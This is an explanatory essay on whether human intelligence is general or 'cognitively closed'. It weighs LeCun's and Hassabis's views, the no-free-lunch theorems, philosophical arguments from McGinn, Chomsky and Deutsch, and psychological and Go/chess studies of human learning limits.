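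LeCun and Hassabis both judge generality by learning. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun likes a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". But LeCun's chess example concerns what people can do with the resources they have, while Hassabis's Turing machine concerns what they could do with unlimited resources, so both could be right. Their real disagreement is about problems we can't imagine, which more paper to work on wouldn't help us solve.

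### Counting what a brain can compute

LeCun supports his view with a calculation. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either active or silent, the brain receives a million bits. A visual task, such as recognising whether a pattern shows a cat, can then be modelled as a Boolean function, a rule that assigns one bit (yes or no) to every possible input.

A million bits can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, or about 10^301,030. A function chooses yes or no independently for each of them, so the number of functions is

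2^(2^1,000,000) ≈ 2^(10^301,030)

LeCun gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000 in an earlier AI Podcast interview, *Yann LeCun*, but that is the number of patterns. His December 2025 post on X gives the correct figure.

He then calculated an upper limit on the number of functions a brain can compute. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each takes 32 bits to describe, the whole network takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. That many bits allow at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different descriptions, so brains of this kind can compute at most that many functions. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* puts the number of synapses at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, but tripling an exponent of 10¹⁵ makes no difference when the other exponent has 301,030 digits. LeCun concludes that we are "ridiculously specialized".

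The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to every finite computer. A machine that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe could compute at most about 2^(10⁸⁰) functions, which is also a vanishingly small share of the total. The argument also works with far fewer than a million inputs. A brain with 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits could at best store a complete table of answers for black-and-white pictures of 7 by 7 cells, of which there are about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. The table for 8 by 8 pictures would be nearly 6,000 times too large, and the table for 17 by 17 pictures would have more entries than the universe has atoms. If failing to compute most functions makes a system specialised, then every possible system is specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes people from anything else.

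Most of the missing functions are also of no conceivable use. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat if one dot changes, but a function chosen at random would give unrelated answers for the two pictures. Nearly all functions are like this, for the same reason that nearly all long strings have no short description. The only way to state such a function is to list its 10^301,030 answers, and no number of examples would help anyone guess the next one. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) mentions the related result that almost all Boolean functions require circuits whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The paper's small simulated networks couldn't compute most functions exactly even with five inputs, for which there are only about 4.3 billion functions.

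A better test of human limits would be a function that has a short description but that people can't learn. In the same interview, LeCun offers a candidate in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently shuffles the fibres. He is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because nerve cells in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and the shuffle would send neighbouring points of the image to distant places. Specifying a shuffle of a million fibres takes only about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, so storage isn't the obstacle. A computer program could work out the original arrangement by noting which fibres tend to be active together.

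Nobody has done this experiment, but related work on ferrets suggests how far a brain can adapt. In *Visual Behaviour Mediated by Retinal Projections Directed to the Auditory Pathway*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) studied ferrets whose nerve fibres from the eye had been surgically rerouted, soon after birth, to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. As adults, the ferrets responded to flashes of light signalled to this region as something seen, though their vision was less sharp than normal. This favours the view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that the brain is a single general learning system, over the older theory that evolution built the mind from many specialised modules. LeCun could fairly answer that the rerouted fibres still formed an orderly map, whereas his imaginary surgeon destroys that order.

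Echolocation is a similar example of adaptation in people. Goldfeder and colleagues list it among the things animals do and humans can't do at a high level. But some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (*Human Click-Based Echolocation*, 2021) taught the skill to 12 blind and 14 sighted people in ten weeks, though they remained far worse at it than bats.

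LeCun also compares our blind spots to heat. A physicist can describe a box of gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, which contain far less information than the position and momentum of every molecule. We call the part we don't know entropy. LeCun thinks the molecules may be moving in some highly structured way that we aren't wired to perceive. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so no person or computer could follow them all. If their motion had a hidden structure, it would have a short description, and failing to find that description would be a true blind spot. The comparison illustrates what a blind spot would be like, but it isn't evidence that we have one.

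### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides in the dispute appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives an exact version that needs nothing but counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs. Then

- exactly k^(n−m) functions fit everything the learner has seen;
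- for any input it hasn't seen, and any output, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give that output.

If all functions are equally likely, each of the k possible answers for an unseen input has probability 1/k, regardless of what the learner has seen or how it reasons.

Suppose three switches control a lamp by some unknown wiring. The switches have 8 settings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible wirings. Someone tries 6 settings and finds that the lamp is on exactly when the first switch is up. Four wirings remain possible, and for each of the two untried settings, two of them turn the lamp on and two leave it off. If the wirings are equally likely, the person can't predict the result of either setting better than a coin toss would, even though the pattern looks obvious.

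David Wolpert and William Macready proved a matching theorem for search in 1997. Let f be a function that gives a value to each of finitely many points, let a be an algorithm that looks for good values without trying any point twice, and let d be the sequence of values it finds in m tries. Then the sum

Σ P(d | f, m, a), taken over all functions f

is the same for every algorithm a. An algorithm that climbs towards higher values therefore finds them no faster, on average over all functions, than one that deliberately heads for lower ones.

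Both theorems depend on giving every function equal weight. Suppose instead that the lamp's wirings have weights of 2^(−complexity), as in universal intelligence, and that "follow the first switch" has a complexity of 3 bits, while the three other remaining wirings, which add exceptions, have 8 bits each. The simple rule then has a weight of 0.125 and each of the others about 0.004, so a person who follows the simple rule will predict an untried setting correctly 94 per cent of the time. Neither theorem gives a reason to prefer these weights to others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* stresses that learning needs unequal starting probabilities, but that learning theory leaves human designers to choose them.

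In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that when the search problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that reassigning a function's values among the points in any way always gives another function in the set. The problems people care about almost certainly don't form such a set, because it would have to include recognising faces in photographs and also recognising faces after every possible scrambling of the photographs.

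Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no single algorithm is best at every problem, a result they cite from Wolpert and Macready. They restate it as the claim that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This is a different claim from the theorem, and it assumes that the system must learn each task separately. A child who learns long multiplication can do infinitely many sums without having practised most of them.

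Goldfeder and colleagues have stronger support from related findings in machine learning. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for the same connections, and many large models now send each query to a specialised part of the network. The researchers therefore expect a system that only folds proteins to do so better than one that also folds laundry. This is a reason to expect specialised machines to outperform people at particular tasks, but not to think that any task is impossible for people. A general learner could still do more in total than any one specialist.

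### What a universal machine can learn

Hassabis's argument also has a gap, because the ability to run any program does not imply the ability to learn any program. A universal computer can run any program it is given, but even BF, the eight-symbol language from Legg and Veness's test, meets that standard, and nobody considers it intelligent.

Learning from examples is harder, and no machine can use it to learn everything that is computable. For any computable learner that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, a program can generate a sequence by running the learner at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. That sequence is computable, yet the learner gets every bit wrong. Shane Legg discussed this limit and proved stronger ones in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006).

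If people are computable learners, then for each person there is some computable sequence that she could never learn to predict from its terms alone. This may not trouble Hassabis much, because writing that sequence would require a complete working model of her, and she could still learn it if given the program and enough paper. But then the claim that people can learn "anything computable" is true only if the data may include the answer. People reach different scientific theories because somebody finds them first, and being able to do a theory's calculations afterwards doesn't explain how anyone found it.

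### Mysteries and universal explainers

Philosophers have argued about closure for much longer than AI researchers have. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to grasping that property. The property is no less real for that, and another kind of mind may grasp it easily. He argues that we are closed in this way to the link between brain and consciousness:

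1. Some natural property of the brain produces consciousness, and a theory of that property would explain how.
2. Introspection shows us our experiences, but not the brain.
3. Perception shows us the brain as an object in space, and nothing we could perceive there would explain experience.
4. When we infer hidden causes from what we perceive, we form concepts of the same general kind as the things perceived. Studying the brain therefore leads only to more physical concepts.
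5. We have no other way to reach the property, so we can't form a concept of it.

Step 4 is the weakest. McGinn supports it with the example of molecules, which people conceived by imagining ordinary objects on a smaller scale. But physicists also describe particles with mathematical objects that resemble nothing anyone has perceived. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, use quantum mechanics to distinguish being unable to grasp a theory intuitively from being unable to form it, which McGinn's argument conflates. People can't picture what quantum mechanics describes and find it deeply counterintuitive, but they have the theory, and it works. The explanation of consciousness might likewise baffle even the people who wrote it down.

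Chomsky's case is broader and doesn't depend on consciousness. He distinguishes problems, which lie within our cognitive reach, from mysteries, which do not. He argues that the mind is biological, like the rest of the body, and that an innate structure which makes some kinds of knowledge easy to acquire makes others hard or impossible, just as the genes that let an embryo grow arms prevent it from growing wings. A child learns a language from scattered examples because it is born ready to consider only certain kinds of grammar. The ability to form scientific theories presumably has a structure too. Since evolution didn't select that structure for matching the truths of physics, it would be a coincidence if every true theory lay within reach.

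This is the no-free-lunch theorem applied to biology, because a learner that generalises from little evidence must favour some hypotheses. But it can favour some without excluding the others. In the lamp example, the person gives the complicated wirings a low weight but can still accept one of them after trying the last two settings. Chomsky needs the stronger premise that some hypotheses have no weight at all, and the fact that children learn languages easily doesn't establish that.

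Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails because a rat doesn't wonder about prime numbers, whereas we can at least state the questions that are supposed to be beyond us. Language also lets us form and parse an unlimited number of sentences, which would include those that state the answers. This is reassuring about the mysteries Chomsky and McGinn name, but it has less force against LeCun, who worries about questions nobody has thought of. Parsing a sentence also doesn't guarantee understanding it. Most people can parse "every even number above two is the sum of two primes" but would not understand a proof of it.

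Deutsch holds the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people universal explainers, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes, given enough time and memory.
2. A brain, with paper if necessary, is such a computer, so other minds can differ from ours in hardware only by their speed and memory.
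3. People can make up any difference in speed and memory with writing, machines and cooperation.
4. To understand something is to have a good explanation of it. People create explanations by guessing and criticising, a method that isn't tied to any subject.
5. People can therefore understand anything that any mind could understand.

If Deutsch is right, human thought can be slow or inferior but has no other limits. He adds that something nobody could ever explain would be the same as magic to us, and that the history of science doesn't support a belief in magic.

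Steps 1 to 3 are fairly secure, but they concern computation rather than understanding. In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. With a good enough book, he could carry out the steps of any program, including one that understood physics far beyond ours, and he might not understand any of it. The conclusion therefore depends on step 4. A laptop running a spreadsheet is as universal as a brain in the sense of step 2, yet it explains nothing, so the ability to explain depends on what program the brain runs. Deutsch points to how far our program has already reached, from farming to cosmology, and infers that it has no built-in boundary. That record is impressive, but it contains only successes, so it wouldn't show a blind spot if we had one.

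The word "people" in these arguments may mean an individual or a society. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry, illustrates the difference. About a hundred mathematicians proved this theorem in several hundred articles totaling well over ten thousand pages, and few if any of them have checked the whole proof. Journals and universities extend human understanding well past the individual if a theorem counts as understood when each part has an expert and the experts trust one another. But if one person has to understand the whole proof, adding experts doesn't help, and the limits of a single brain matter a great deal.

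### How much people can hold in mind, and how fast

Psychologists have measured some of those limits. In 1956, George Miller put the capacity of working memory at about seven items. Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) and argued that people reach seven by silently rehearsing the items or grouping them. When an experiment prevents both, he argued, most adults hold between three and five.

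One common experiment briefly shows N coloured squares, then a blank screen, then the squares again with one marked. The person has to say whether the marked square has changed colour. If people hold K of the N squares in mind and guess about the rest, one can work out K from their answers:

K = N × (H − F)

H is the share of real changes that a person reports, and F is the share of unchanged squares that they wrongly report as changed. For example, if someone is shown 8 squares and has an H of 0.7 and an F of 0.2, K is 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4.

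A similar limit appears in reasoning. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of effects that depend on one another. A three-variable example could be that fertiliser helps tomatoes more in sun than in shade, and that this difference is greater in clay than in sand. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three variables to four, and with five variables people did no better than chance.

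These results show a limit on how many items a person can grasp at once, but not on how much each item can contain, so a theory with ten interacting variables is not necessarily out of reach. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who could at first repeat about 7 random digits and, after more than 230 hours of practice, could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and learnt to hear groups of digits as running times, so he remembered "3492" as 3:49.2, a fast time for the mile. Mathematicians do something similar when they name a complicated structure and then reason with the name. People can also use paper to work through ten variables a few at a time. The measurements therefore support slowness and inferiority. They would support closure only if some explanation couldn't be divided into named parts, and nobody has identified one.

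Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured the speed of human thought rather than its capacity. They estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for instance, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. To solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, a competitor must first memorise which of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements it is in, which takes 65 bits. One champion did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Other activities give similar figures, mostly below 50 bits a second.

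In *The Brain Works at More than 10 Bits per Second* (2025), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that such tasks leave out most of what the brain does. When a person walks across rough ground, for example, the brain continuously adjusts the pull of many muscles without any deliberate effort to do so. This is a good objection to the figure as a measure of the brain. It matters less for the question of what people can understand, because understanding a theory doesn't depend on the reflexes that keep a person upright.

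At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in about 4 gigabytes in a hundred years. Taking in LeCun's description of a brain, which is 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, would require about ten million years. Slowness is therefore a practical kind of closure, because no individual will ever take in an explanation that can't be compressed below a few gigabytes. If the critics are right that the true rate is ten times higher, the limit is 40 gigabytes. McGinn and Chomsky have a different kind of closure in mind. Their mysteries could have explanations that fit on a page, and we can't tell from a count of bits whether we would understand them.

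### What players learnt from Go and chess programs

Programs that play games better than people let researchers test whether people can learn from a stronger intelligence. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They simulated 58 billion positions with a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice.

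The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available for training. Players also departed from known sequences of moves more often, and the quality of their new moves improved.

The study is observational, so it can't rule out other causes, though the timing makes the programs by far the most likely cause. A program also judged the moves, so players who merely copied similar programs would seem to improve. Even so, the result is probably the best evidence that human thought is slow. Thousands of professionals, who had strong reasons to find better moves, missed them for at least 66 years. They then adopted them within a few years of seeing them, so the moves were evidently within human ability.

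Understanding a chess move is harder than copying it, and in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, Hassabis and colleagues (2023) tried to teach the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. They searched its neural network for concepts, represented as directions in the patterns of activity that chess positions produce, and kept only those that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated the concept and checked that the network then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

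Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, without any explanation in words. Finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it is unclear whether they learned the concepts, got used to the puzzles, or learned to guess which moves AlphaZero tends to choose. The grandmasters had already solved many thousands of chess puzzles, though, so a little extra practice seems unlikely to explain their improvement. Their mistakes in the first stage support inferiority, while their later improvement is evidence against closure for these particular concepts.

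This result is much weaker evidence about the other concepts. Schut and colleagues discarded every concept that they couldn't teach to another network. That is sensible if the aim is to help chess players, but any concept truly beyond people would probably have been among those discarded. Someone looking for cognitive closure would instead need to find concepts that a second network learns easily but grandmasters fail to learn after months of lessons. Deutsch could still attribute such a failure to slowness and argue that the grandmasters needed more time.
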